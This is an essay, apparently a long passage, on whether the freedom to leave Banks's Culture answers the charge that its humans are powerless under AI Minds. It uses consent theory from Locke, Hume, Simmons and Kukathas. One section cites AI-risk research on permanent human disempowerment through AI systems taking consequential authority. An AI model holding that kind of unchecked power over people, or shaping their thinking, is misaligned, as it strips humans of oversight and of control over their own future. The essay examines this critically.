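# Does the Freedom to Leave the Culture Answer the Charge That Its Humans Are Powerless?

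## The Culture, its Minds and the complaint that humans there are powerless

The Culture is a fictional civilisation in ten books by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, published between 1987 and 2012. About thirty trillion people belong to it, humans and machines together, and they live without money, laws or compulsory work. Nearly all of them live on ships and habitats run by Minds, artificial intelligences far more capable than any human. The humans are healthy, long-lived and mostly happy. Critics still object that these humans have no power over the society around them, and that this wrongs them however well they live (the powerlessness objection). Defenders of the Culture often answer that anyone who dislikes the arrangement may leave, or refuse the parts they do not want, and that the Culture does no wrong to people who could leave but stay (the exit reply).

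### How the Culture works

Banks's essay about the setting, *A few notes on The Culture*, puts the founding some nine thousand years in the past. Ships and habitats belonging to seven or eight humanoid species allied to get free of the states and corporations they had grown out of, so the Culture itself began with a departure. Earth had no part in this, and Banks uses "human" loosely in these books. He thought leaving would be easier in space than on a planet, because a habitat that can feed and power itself is hard to besiege, and a ruler who destroys it loses whatever it would have produced.

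Most citizens live on Orbitals. An Orbital is a ring about three million kilometres across that circles a star and spins to provide gravity and a day of roughly 24 hours. A finished one may eventually hold fifty billion people. The Hub at its centre houses the controlling AI, often a Mind, which runs transport, manufacturing, maintenance and communications. Other citizens live in hollowed-out asteroids or on ships. The largest ships carry millions and, by Banks's estimate, can do at least as much as a large state. A ship's Mind is to the ship what a brain is to a body. The Culture also has drones, which are mobile machines of roughly human intelligence. For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed its new AIs within broad limits: they make each one want to live, to experience and to understand.

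Automatic factories make whatever people ask for. Banks gives the factory work to machines too simple to be conscious, so the system exploits nobody. Human labour has become hard to distinguish from a hobby. Genetic alteration gives almost everyone a superb immune system, the ability to switch off pain, and glands that release mood-altering drugs on command. People can change sex at will over about a year. They usually die after 350 to 400 years, though anyone may choose immortality, or go into storage and wake in more interesting times.

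The Culture has manners instead of laws, and the usual penalty for bad manners is no longer being invited to parties. The Culture offers a murderer treatment and assigns him a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life and makes sure he never murders again. Any citizen may propose a vote on any issue.

Banks admits that humans and drones are unnecessary for running the starships, and he describes their status aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The remark covers only ships, where a minority live, and it applies to machines of human-level intelligence as well as to humans. But Orbitals hardly need their humans more. The Hub or some other machine usually carries out what people have voted for, and the humans who take turns in office act more as liaison officers than as an executive. Banks also grants that these people would find a life of pure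 enjoyment slightly empty. They need the good works of Contact, the part of the Culture that studies and deals with other civilisations, to feel "vicariously useful". The average citizen rarely even sees a Contact ship.

The question matters beyond literary criticism because people who build AI name the Culture as the future they want. Elon Musk, whose companies make both rockets and AI models, called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in 2018 and has named several SpaceX craft after Culture ships, as Tobias Carroll recounts in Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025). In the summer of 2026, according to Niall Ferguson's column in The Free Press, Musk told an interviewer from The Economist that his ideas about the impact of AI came straight from Banks. Carroll doubts that Musk has taken the right lessons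 from the books. Raven, in *cultural critique commencing* (2026), wonders how left-wing fans and the technology industry's free-market magnates can both treat the same society as a model, and suspects that both are closer to the liberal centre than they would like to think. Musk's admiration turns a fictional setting into a rough statement of aims, but engineers can't make an AI kind just by writing it that way, as Banks could with his Minds.

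### Four forms of the powerlessness objection

"Powerless" covers several complaints that critics tend to run together. At least four are worth keeping apart:

1. **Unchecked will.** Humans live under the power of Minds, and nothing outside the Minds' own wishes obliges them to treat humans well.
2. **No effective say.** Humans cannot change the decisions that govern the life they share.
3. **No useful part.** Nothing that matters depends on what humans do.
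4. **Lost future.** Humans, taken together, no longer decide what becomes of humanity.

Each can be true without the others. An enforceable charter would stop the Minds from acting unchecked but leave the humans just as idle. A human assembly with real authority would give people a say, but most of them would still have nothing useful to do. A tyrant's engineer, by contrast, does useful work without having any say.

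*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, by the critic Alan Jacobs (The New Atlantis, 2009), makes the fullest case that the Minds' will is unchecked. Jacobs writes that all power in the Culture remains with the Minds. The Mind of a ship or Orbital controls its every function and monitors all its inhabitants to make sure they are content; citizens can tell it to stop listening to them, and it appears to comply. Minds also influence how people think, having invented Marain, the Culture's language, to shape the consciousness of its speakers. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone notices changes in the personality of Gurgeh, the Culture's champion game-player, after he has spent a long time speaking the language of a harsher empire. Jacobs adds that the Minds also oversee entertainment and hormones. The hormones are weak evidence, since by his own description the glands work at the citizen's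 command. The language is much better evidence because nobody chooses a mother tongue.

Jacobs says that no Mind ever harms a person and does not accuse the Minds of mistreating their own citizens, but the Culture's dealings with outsiders give him doubts. Contact once secretly interfered with the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, hoping to make them more equal, and set off a civil war that killed billions. At the end of *Look to Windward* (2000), a Culture assassin kills a Chelgrian with elaborate cruelty, though there are no witnesses to frighten. Jacobs asks what would happen if Minds of near-infinite power became malicious. Banks's essay says that machines with defective personalities must choose between redesign, a smaller role and a constrained exile, but nothing in the essay suggests that humans could impose any of these on a Mind that refused. Banks presumes that the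 Minds want the Culture to be egalitarian. A commenter in *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to*, an online discussion of the novels, says that this is why the Culture is egalitarian, but finds it hard to understand why beings so unlike humans would want it to be.

Some readers go further and take the novels for a dystopia in disguise. They note that trillions of people descended from several species hold remarkably similar values, that hardly anyone in the books threatens the social order, and that nobody raises a private army of clones although the technology would allow it. They infer that somebody must be managing the population, through its genes or through propaganda too subtle to notice. The inference is shaky, because most of the novels follow Contact and its covert branch, Special Circumstances, outside the Culture and show little of domestic life. Banks also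 supplies more ordinary explanations for the lack of unrest, among them good education, ridicule, slap-drones and absorbing games for would-be emperors. The same readers have a better point when they say that comfort is only a foundation, and that people who have it still want justice and self-determination. This complaint, that people have no effective say, stands even if nobody has tampered with them.

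Voting in the Culture may not decide anything important. In *Trying to defeat the Culture* (2018), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, one participant who admires the Culture's equality still calls it a benign dictatorship from the humans' point of view. Another calls its government an oligarchy of Minds, and objects that the Minds let Banks skip the tedious business of mass democracy. Banks himself argues that a morally decent planned economy requires "continual, intimate and decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry" in choosing its goals. He then remarks that the Culture has gone beyond planning altogether, to an economy hardly distinct from the rest of society, but does not explain whether citizens still participate decisively. He also says that the levers of power are very widely distributed and very short.

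Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, is the main critic to argue that the Culture's humans have no useful part. *Amputation of Destiny* compares the Culture with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children supposedly defeat the White Witch but the lion Aslan does it for them. Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's humans contribute as little as those children do. When they want something, they ask a Mind and the Mind provides it, so they have little reason to grow stronger or cleverer, and over four centuries they do neither. He argues that the Minds could manage without humans, while humans have a need "to be needed" that nothing in the Culture meets. He thinks Contact's good works do not help, because a Mind could do all of that work better and faster, and people do not find meaning in a role handed to them for that purpose. He would either keep superintelligences off the humans' playing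 field or give human-level people a different emotional make-up, so that being overshadowed does not hurt them.

Yudkowsky separates this from the complaint about unchecked will. He imagines a science-fiction fan who says that the only trouble with the Culture is the meddling, which a law against big Minds interfering with small ones would fix. Yudkowsky replies that he means the Minds themselves, and asks whether people wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around. The fan protests that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the rest. Yudkowsky answers that the Minds are then a necessary evil. This is more a debating win than a proof, because a thing can be indispensable without being an evil, and plenty of people would rather live near a great pianist than be the best pianist in town.

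Commenters under his essay tried to find a productive role for the humans. One invoked comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Another worked out why that fails here. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets from a unit of resources, and a human can make one widget or one gadget. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the human gives up only one, so as long as both exist anyway, the human should make widgets. If the Mind divides its effort equally, together they produce 1,000 gadgets and 501 widgets, one of which is the human's. But the matter that sustains the human could sustain a second Mind, and two Minds could produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade therefore gives humans a productive role only if someone has already decided to keep them.

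The last complaint, about a lost future, also appears in Yudkowsky's essay and gives the essay its title. He asks whether existing people should grow in intelligence at a comfortable pace and eventually decide "what sort of galaxy to create, and how to people it", or whether a superintelligence should decide for them and start making Minds at once. He argues that people now alive might prefer to remain the main characters for now, and that he has no business taking that choice from them, though he doesn't rule out ever creating Minds. One commenter pointed out that among six billion people, somebody will want to grow very fast, will reach the level of a Mind long before everyone else, and will make the others superfluous just as a machine would have done. The commenter added that holding that person back because others are not ready is an odd moral stance.

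A more exact version of the complaint about the future comes from research on AI risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three extreme outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. It defines the last as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic way to restore it, "potentially despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". People who live as well as Culture citizens can therefore meet this definition. Disempowerment can happen without a disaster, as consequential authority passes to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, and the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, making the loss permanent.

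Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each of those steps needs its own evidence, and that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment. Humans who have delegated a great deal may still have effective decision rights, the ability to replace the systems they rely on, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this test the Culture is a harder case than its critics suppose. Authority has plainly passed to the Minds, and since AIs design the AIs, humans do not appear to control who the next Minds will be. Yet citizens formally still have the right to put any question to a vote, and Banks never shows them trying to take power back and failing. Perhaps they could not take it back, or perhaps they have never wanted to, and the definition treats those two situations very differently.

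### The exit reply

The exit reply does not deny that humans in the Culture lack power. It denies that the lack wrongs them. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Any human in the Culture may emigrate to another civilisation.
2. Any human may join others in breaking away from the Culture, wholly or in part.
3. Any human may stay and refuse enhancement, keeping a body without the usual genetic alterations.
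4. So every human who lives the ordinary Culture life under the Minds could do otherwise, and lives it by choice.
5. An arrangement does not wrong people by leaving them without power if they are free to leave or refuse it.
6. Therefore the Culture does not wrong its humans by leaving them without power.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about the fiction, and Banks gives each some support. He writes of people who renounce the Culture for a society that suits them better, on terms that Contact supervises. He also describes the Peace faction, which split off over a war and never fully rejoined (the Culture's breakaway groups are collectively called the Ulterior), and people who stay "human-basic" for aesthetic or philosophical reasons. Refusing enhancement differs from the other two routes, because someone who declines drug glands gives up a benefit but still lives on an Orbital that a Mind runs.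 If the complaint is about the Minds' power, only emigrating and breaking away even look like ways to escape that power. Premise 5 is a moral claim, which close reading cannot settle.

Hardly anyone has made this argument at length. Banks provides material for it but never draws the conclusion. His essay mentions leaving the Culture in a passage on megalomaniacs, as one of the things that happen to people who want more power than the Culture will give them. The New Atlantis's comment page for Jacobs's essay has six comments, two of them by Jacobs, and none raises the freedom to leave. Early commenters on *Amputation of Destiny* argue about whether humans could become Minds and whether either needs the other.

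The reply appears instead in passing, in readers' discussions, and often in answer to some other charge. In *Trying to defeat the Culture*, one participant was responding to an essay by the philosopher Joseph Heath, which they took to be equating the Culture with the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every society they meet. The participant answered that the Culture, unlike the Borg, stays on friendly terms with breakaway groups such as the Elench and gladly lets a valuable eccentric like the *Sleeper Service* go its own way, and asked why so many of the books concern people and Minds who left. This is a good answer to the charge of forced assimilation, but a weaker one to the powerlessness objection, because the Elench are an organised faction and the *Sleeper Service* is a ship with a Mind of its own, and neither shows what an ordinary human could do. Another participant claimed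 that nobody in the Culture is ever forced to do anything, but the slap-drone does not fit that description very well.

Elsewhere, defenders usually make this reply when Culture citizens are compared to pets. They point out that citizens can leave and pets cannot, though one cat owner replied that his cat leaves and returns whenever it likes. A more ambitious version of the reply is that if rule by the Minds were unpopular, most humans would have left for the breakaway groups long ago, and most have not. This version treats staying as evidence of approval, which is a different claim from premise 5. If half the population left tomorrow, the evidence of approval would collapse, but premise 5 would defend the Culture just as well as before.

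## What a right to leave could prove

People who defend the Culture by pointing to the freedom to leave may be making any of three claims. The first is that a person who could leave but stays has agreed to the arrangement. The second is that a society that lets people leave wrongs nobody inside it, whether or not they have agreed to anything. The third is that rulers who can lose their subjects have a reason to treat them well.

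The claim about rulers is causal, and the economist Albert Hirschman and the philosopher Robert Nozick both worked on versions of it. The claims about consent and about the open door are moral. Either moral claim, if true, would be enough to support premise 5 of the exit reply, that powerlessness does not wrong people who are free to leave.

### Consent by staying

Consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong. Operating on a patient, for example, would be assault without the patient's consent. If the Culture's humans have consented to the Minds running things, they have given the Minds a right to do so and can hardly complain when the Minds use it.

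Defenders can't skip this step by pointing out how well everyone lives. Alan Jacobs's essay in The New Atlantis describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, A. John Simmons (1979) takes the mark of political liberalism to be that it puts liberty before forced happiness. On the consent theory he examines, even a man born into a perfect state is free to decline the bonds of membership.

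The idea that staying is consent goes back at least to Plato. In his dialogue *Crito*, an Athenian court has condemned Socrates to death, and his friend Crito urges him to escape from prison. In the passage *The Speech of the Laws*, Socrates imagines how the laws of Athens would answer. They would say that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may take his goods and go where he pleases, and that anyone who stays has entered into an implied contract to obey. They would add that Socrates has stayed more than most. He has left the city only once to see the games at the Isthmus, and otherwise only on military service. He raised his children in Athens, and at his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty but said he preferred death.

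The Athenian offer was better than the Culture's in at least two ways. An emigrant from Athens kept his goods, while someone who renounces the Culture loses access to its technology. The laws also told Socrates that he must either obey them or convince them that they were wrong, so a citizen who disliked a law could try to change it instead of leaving. The powerlessness objection is partly that the Culture's humans can't do this effectively. If that is right, the Athenian argument is weaker when applied to the Culture, because it relied on citizens being able to persuade as well as leave.

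In *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke (1689) turned the idea into a general theory. He argues that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to it, whether he owns land there, lodges for a week or merely travels on the highway. He must obey only while that enjoyment lasts, and afterwards he may join another commonwealth or begin a new one with others in some empty part of the world. The Culture offers much the same options. Locke denies them to anyone who has consented expressly, because he thinks express consent binds a person for good. He also holds that a father can't bind his children, so each person has to consent for himself on coming of age.

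But Locke adds that living quietly under a country's laws does not make anyone a member of it. He compares such a resident to a man staying with another family, who has to follow the rules of the house while he is there. Banks calls the humans aboard Culture ships "guests", and writes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour. Locke's tacit consent would explain why a guest should put up with the ship's rules, but not why a person who was born aboard and has never lived anywhere else should be only a guest.

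The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), thought it absurd to say that most people consent to their government by staying in their country. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and who doesn't consent to the captain's authority by remaining, since he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

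The Culture would presumably put this man ashore. Its citizens have no wages to lose, their education never ends, and they have plenty of ships to travel on. But people born on an Orbital, like the man who came aboard asleep, never chose to be there. Hume also objected that staying can amount to consent only where a person thinks the matter depends on his choice, and that most people inquire into their rulers' authority no more than they inquire into gravity. A better exit does not answer this objection, and Culture citizens may well question the Minds' authority just as little.

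Hume allowed that a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws comes close to giving real tacit consent. Many Culture citizens are in a similar position. Banks estimates that up to a tenth of them may be travelling in space at any one time, and an adult who boards a ship knowing that a Mind runs it has accepted that Mind for the voyage. But she steps off onto an Orbital that another Mind runs, and she has never had an occasion to accept or reject government by Minds.

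### Simmons's conditions on an Orbital

Simmons agrees that silence can be consent. In his example, a company chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so the board members have all consented. Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count as consent. We can apply each one to a woman of forty who was born on an Orbital and has never left the Culture.

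For a Culture citizen's staying to count as consent, it must be perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and she must be aware of this. She probably knows that she may leave. But a guest can know she is free to leave a party without supposing that she grants the host any rights by staying. Nothing in Banks's essay suggests that anyone tells Culture citizens that staying has this effect.

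There must be a definite period in which she can object, and she must know how to do it. Athens came closer to this than the Culture does, because its offer took effect once a young man had come of age and looked around. People in the Culture usually choose a name for themselves in their teens, but Banks mentions no occasion on which they choose or decline the Culture. The board's silence means something because the chairman asks for objections at a particular moment. If he had told them in January that they could object to anything whenever they liked, he could infer very little from their silence in June. This weakens the defence that objections are always in order in the Culture because any citizen may propose a vote on anything at any time.

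The point at which it becomes too late to object must also be obvious. The Culture has no such point, since a citizen can leave at thirty or at three hundred. This is much better for her than a deadline, but it also means that forty years of staying don't prove she has chosen to stay, because she may just not have got round to leaving.

Objecting must be reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board whose members can dissent only by turning a perfect back handspring. The Culture meets this condition well, probably better than any real state, because leaving an Orbital takes little more than a ship. The ship will usually have its own Mind, so the woman needs a Mind's cooperation to get away from Minds, but Banks gives no sign that Minds refuse.

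Finally, the consequences of objecting must not be extremely bad for her. Simmons says that board members' silence would not be consent if they could dissent only by resigning and forfeiting their company benefits. The Culture's terms are uncomfortably close to this, because someone who renounces the Culture gives up its technology, and Contact makes sure that she doesn't start with too great an advantage over the people she joins. A defender might reply that she loses only what those people never had. Whether her loss is extreme depends on whether we compare her with her new neighbours or her old ones, and Simmons's condition doesn't specify which comparison to use.

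So the woman has not consented, mainly because nobody asked her. The Culture could fix this fairly easily. A Hub could ask each adult whether Minds should run their home, allow a year for the answer, and let people who said no keep their medicine. The Culture once did something similar when its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight the Idiran War and the minority declared itself neutral, but that vote was only about the war.

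### A defence of consent by residence

Stephen Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, thinks that tests like Simmons's ask too much. He thinks people can consent without intending to. At a port terminal in Barbados he saw a sign saying that anyone who entered consented to inspection. He walked in wanting only to reach the town, and plainly consented by doing so. He also thinks people can consent by staying even if they don't intend to stay. If a host announces that guests who stay past ten agree to help pay for the cleaning, a guest who hears this and then loses track of the time still owes the money. Nor must people realise that staying is consent, so long as they ought to realise it. Educated adults understand that they submit to another country's government when they travel there, and Puryear thinks it is a small step to see that staying in their own country works the same way.

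That step is harder to take in the Culture, which has no laws. A person who moves from one Orbital to another meets different manners but never enters another jurisdiction, so she has no experience of submitting to a government that she could apply to her own home. It is also unclear what she would be consenting to. Puryear defends consent to a state's lawful actions, so the law limits what that consent covers, whereas no law limits what a Mind may do.

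Puryear's reply to Hume is more useful to the Culture's defenders. He borrows a case from Locke, in which a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. The man can't leave, but he stays willingly because he wants to be there. Puryear concludes that people stay voluntarily when they want to stay, whatever else they could have done, and he guesses that fewer than ten per cent of people in the United States stay only because they can't get out. Most humans in the Culture would surely pass this test, but so would the man in the locked room. If wanting to stay is enough for consent, the freedom to leave adds nothing to the argument.

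Puryear makes an exception for people whose wants come from brainwashing, or from conditioning that overrides their reason and leaves them unable to respond to good reasons to leave. He thinks patriotic songs and pledges at school fall well short of that. Marain, which the Minds designed to shape its speakers' thinking, is a harder case. Culture education also repeatedly teaches people that they are lucky to live there. Still, some of them find reasons to leave, and Banks notes that not everyone in the Culture speaks Marain. This influence is probably not brainwashing, but it does mean that the Minds have done much to form the wishes that are supposed to show that people accept them.

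Suppose a resident tells the Hub of her Orbital every morning that she does not accept its authority, but stays because she loves the sea and her friends. By Simmons's standard, she has not consented. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can rebut, and the resident's daily protest is such evidence. (Davis finds express consent chiefly in seeking to vote, so the Culture's referendums would be better evidence of consent than the size of its population.) Puryear, however, would have to count her as consenting, because what matters to him is whether she stays willingly, not what she thinks of the government. It is hard to see how that kind of consent could answer her complaint.

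Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. The Culture would do well by this measure, because hardly anyone in the novels opposes the Minds. But Hume's example of a usurper suggests caution. The usurper keeps his troops so disciplined that nobody complains for ten or twelve years. Then the old king returns with an army, and the people greet him with joy. If living quietly under the king is consent, they had consented to the usurper too. The Minds are not usurpers backed by troops, but people could stay quiet under them either because they approved or because they saw no point in objecting.

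Evidence of approval, such as the small number of people who leave, is not a substitute for consent either. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of Simmons's 1976 article, distinguishes consent as an attitude from consent as an act that can change people's rights and duties. The attitude can exist without the act, as when a homeowner admires a burglar's taste but hasn't given him permission to take the silver. Simmons thinks only the act matters to political obligation.

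### Kukathas and the open door

A defender of the Culture can say that the freedom to leave is enough, even if nobody there has consented to anything. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas makes a strong version of this argument in his book *The Liberal Archipelago*. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2003), a review of the book, explains that left-leaning liberals tend to support special rights for minority groups, to protect their cultures, but think the groups should give their own members liberal rights. Kukathas would instead give the groups no special rights but let them run themselves illiberally, and members who don't like it can leave.

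A group's authority over its members is therefore legitimate as long as they are free to leave, even if they never promised anything. Much of ordinary life already works this way. Churches lay down doctrine, some universities have strict speech codes, and religious schools discriminate in hiring, though it would plainly be unjust for a state to impose such rules on its citizens.

Kukathas writes about groups whose members can leave for the wider society around them. For most people born in it, the Culture is the wider society. They could leave for another civilisation, since Banks imagines a few dozen major spacefaring ones and hundreds of minor ones. This galaxy of separate societies rather resembles an archipelago. But the Culture is one of the more energetic civilisations, and Contact tries to influence how others develop, so someone who leaves to get away from the Minds may settle in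 a society that the Minds are quietly influencing.

Freedom to leave does not excuse wrongs done to people who stay. Suppose a warehouse manager shouts insults at a packer all Monday, and the warehouse across the road would hire her on Tuesday at the same wage. She is much better off than a packer with nowhere else to go, who might have to put up with years of this. But the manager still wronged her on Monday. If her freedom to quit excused him, any employer could avoid blame for abusing his staff by posting a list of jobs elsewhere.

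Other treatment is wrong only when people can't get away from it. A monk who has vowed obedience has no say in how the abbot runs the monastery, but the abbot doesn't wrong him by giving orders as long as he can leave. The exit reply works only if powerlessness in the Culture is more like the monk's obedience than the packer's treatment on Monday. In some ways it is, since the Minds don't insult or cheat their humans. But the monk chose the monastery as an adult who knew the world outside. A Culture citizen is more like a woman who was born in the monastery and has always been free to leave. The abbot surely owes her more than he owes the monk, perhaps including a say in running the only home she has known.

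A larger example raises the same problem for premise 5. Imagine that a rich and well-run country abolishes elections and offers every citizen a free flight to any country that will take them. Those who stay are safe, healthy and comfortable. Most people in democracies would think the government had wronged its citizens, even if it made leaving more comfortable. A defender of the Culture could say that this government took away its citizens' votes, whereas the Minds took nothing away. That is a real difference, but the citizens' children, who never had a vote, seem to have as good a complaint as their parents.

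The best answer open to Kukathas is to separate legitimacy from goodness. He can agree that the manager behaves badly, and that a harsh sect wrongs its members, and still ask who is entitled to make them change. To correct every unjust group, someone would need the power to inspect them all and to impose a view of justice that many of them reject. That power could do more harm than the groups do. A right to leave protects members without creating it, and it also respects people who see the faults of their community perfectly well and prefer it to anything outside. (Susan Okin and Brian Barry, among others, doubt that the door is really open when leaving costs a member so much.)

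This argument gives outsiders a strong reason not to invade the Culture and force the Minds to share power. But critics of the Culture are asking whether its humans have a just complaint, not whether anyone should invade. If legitimacy and goodness are separate, people in a fully legitimate group may still have many just complaints. Kukathas's worry about a power that can inspect and correct every community also fits the Minds fairly well.

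### The two versions against the four complaints

How much either version could achieve depends on which form of the powerlessness objection it has to meet.

| Complaint | If staying is consent | If an open door is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked will | Consent might authorise the Minds' power, though Locke denies that anyone can consent to absolute, arbitrary rule. | A person can get away from the Minds that run her home. Nothing new limits their power over those who stay. |
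| No effective say | This is where consent would help most, because people can hand decisions to others. Someone would have to ask them first. | She can choose between societies, but she gains no say in the decisions of this one. |
| No useful part | Consent might waive the complaint, but it gives nobody anything useful to do. | This is where leaving helps most, because she can go where others need her. |
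| Lost future | She can give up her own share, but not her children's or anyone else's. | She gains no share by going, and the Minds go on deciding for those who remain. |

Locke and Simmons disagree about whether consent could ever authorise unchecked rule. Locke held that a man has no power over his own life, and so cannot agree to put himself under someone else's absolute and arbitrary power. Simmons thinks that he sometimes can. In his view, a promise to a villain binds unless the promised act is itself villainous, and people can likewise bind themselves to an unjust government, though a duty to fight injustice may outweigh the obligation. If Locke is right, unchecked rule by Minds would not be authorised even if all thirty trillion citizens signed a consent form. The right to leave faces a different objection from philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who think that freedom requires the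 absence of domination. Their objection is that a Mind that could interfere at will with everyone on its Orbital still has that power, even if they are free to leave.

People who feel useless gain the most from leaving. Someone who moves from an Orbital to a poor planet can teach or nurse the sick, and people there would be worse off without her. If a patient would die tonight without her care, she has no great reason to care that a distant Mind could have done the work better and chose not to. Yudkowsky raised roughly that objection to Contact's good works.

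### A share in the future

The complaint about the lost future concerns humans collectively, so one person's departure does little to answer it. Suppose a woman leaves her Orbital for a planet that governs itself. She no longer shares the Culture's future, and she can vote on her new planet's taxes and wars, but she has no more influence than before over what happens to the trillions she left behind.

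It wouldn't help much if many people left, either. If half the population left, they could govern themselves, but the Minds would still decide for the other half. If everyone left, humans might again control their future together, provided the Minds let them. But trillions of people can't leave together without a way to decide together, and an individual right to leave doesn't give them one. The Culture's referendums might, if the Minds carried out the result.

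The best evidence that leaving can win back a share in the future is the Culture itself, which began as a breakaway and whose founders' descendants now help to shape the galaxy. Locke thought that human governments had multiplied in much the same way. People left the rule they were born under and set up new commonwealths, as long as there was room, until stronger ones swallowed the weaker. But the Culture's founders took their ships and habitats with them, and an emigrant who gives up Culture technology has no comparable prospects. A breakaway group that brings Minds along has better prospects, but its humans may again be powerless beside them.

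Children make the complaint harder to answer, whether their parents stay or leave. If a father can't give away his child's liberty, as Locke held, then a parent's decision to stay under the Minds doesn't settle the matter for the next generation. A parent who leaves also decides for the child, who grows up without the Culture's technology and may not find it easy to go back, because the Culture takes some people in but doesn't generally encourage immigration.

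A blunter defence is that nobody ever had a claim to a share in humanity's future. In practice, hardly anyone has had one. Hume remarked that a majority of seven hundred men settled the English succession for nearly ten million people at the Revolution of 1688, and that fewer than a tenth of those bound by the laws of democratic Athens had ever voted on one. In a perfect democracy of thirty trillion, each person's share would be too small to notice. It is also hard to say who owes people this share, because in Banks's account the Minds did not seize power from the humans.

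This answer works well against the idea that each person has a claim to influence, but less well against the idea that people have a collective claim to it. No single voter can detect her own effect on an election, but a country governed by its voters is still very different from one governed by its generals. Hume's figures show that most people have lived without a say, but most people have also lived without legal protection from their rulers, and that hardly proves they had no claim to protection. Hume might reply that general opinion is the only standard in moral questions, and that general opinion in the Culture seems to favour the Minds. A critic would point out that the Minds have had thousands of years to influence that opinion.

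The freedom to leave does not settle whether people have a claim to a share in deciding the future. If nobody has such a claim, the Minds do no wrong by keeping the decisions to themselves, and that would be true even on an Orbital nobody could leave. If people do have one, being free to move to another civilisation does not satisfy it.

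## People who leave alone or refuse enhancement

Banks writes in his essay that someone who renounces the Culture loses its technology. Contact supervises her arrival elsewhere so that she has no great advantage over the people already there, and it may still interfere "if it sees fit".

Banks mentions no end date for the supervision, no test for when Contact may interfere, and nobody a leaver could appeal to. He calls the exile of misfit AIs "similarly constrained", so he seems to regard the human departure as a constrained exile too. But he also mentions no fee or waiting period, and nobody has to give a reason for leaving.

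The terms are strictest for a megalomaniac who owns a starship. His ship has no AI, and he may fly it to some backward planet, hoping to become its god or emperor. Contact is "equally free" to follow him anywhere and do whatever it thinks appropriate to stop him harming the people he meets. These two freedoms are hardly equal in practice, and Banks calls the ship futile for anyone who wants to escape the Culture completely.

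*Excession* (1996) adds two less familiar exits in a list of ways a Culture life can end, which Leach (2018) quotes in *Iain M. Banks*. People may go into Storage or accept a standing invitation left by certain Elder civilisations. Storage takes a person out of the present but leaves her body in the care of a Mind. The Elder invitations may lead somewhere Contact can't follow, but Banks calls them "essentially inscrutable", so people accept them without knowing what they involve.

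Banks wrote the essay in 1994, after two of the three stories in which he shows a human leaving the Culture for another society. He wasn't following a set of rules in those stories, and the people in them leave on quite different terms.

### Linter stays on Earth

In "The State of the Art" (1989), the Contact ship *Arbitrary* secretly observes Earth in 1977. Diziet Sma, one of its human crew, wants the Culture to reveal itself and help. Her colleague Li wants to destroy the planet. Dervley Linter wants to stay and live as a native.

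Linter thinks people on Earth are real because they live the way they have to, while people in the Culture live the way they want to. In the teaching notes *Utopias Module Week 12*, Sawyer asks whether a citizen of Utopia can voluntarily reject it, and quotes Linter's complaint that Earth has hope where the Culture has statistics and leaves nothing to chance. Sma replies that Earth's humans are no more natural than the Culture's, just as an amoeba is no more natural than a human for being cruder. Leach agrees, since evolution changed humans too. This answers Linter's claim about nature, but he could drop that claim and still say that on Earth more depends on what people do.

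Linter gives up more than the terms in Banks's essay require. He has his drug glands removed and his immune system altered so that he can catch infections. Yee (2000), in a review of the collection *The State of the Art*, describes this as having his body "crippled". Linter would say the opposite, because he calls the Culture's people "self-mutilated". Whether these changes count as a loss from leaving therefore depends partly on who is judging. He also needed the Culture's technology to renounce it, because no surgeon on Earth in 1977 could have removed his drug glands.

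The *Arbitrary* could have refused Linter's request, because in Leach's account the ship decides whether he may remain. It thinks he is wrong, but explains that "when I couldn't reasonably decide he was mad" it did what he asked, keeping as close to the Culture's basic principles as it could. The ship therefore believed it needed a good reason to stop him, which is a real protection for Linter. But it also decided what counted as a good reason and whether it had one. A surgeon asked to amputate a healthy leg would also ask whether the patient was sane, but that patient can go to another surgeon.

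Leach takes the episode as evidence that humans and AIs in the Culture are equals, each free to act within the same liberal framework. She also compares their relationship to that of a child and a parent. That comparison fits this episode better, because the ship assessed Linter's sanity and a similar assessment by Linter would have had no consequences for the ship.

Culture people carry terminals, pen-shaped devices that connect them to the nearest Mind. In *The Player of Games*, a terminal can relay the scream of someone falling off a cliff in time for the Hub to send a drone to catch him in mid-air. Linter calls his terminal "just a formality", though someone who refused to use one risked making the ship feel responsible if he came to harm. Muggers later stab Linter to death in New York. A ship with that kind of technology would surely have been able to save him, as long as it was within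 range and paying attention.

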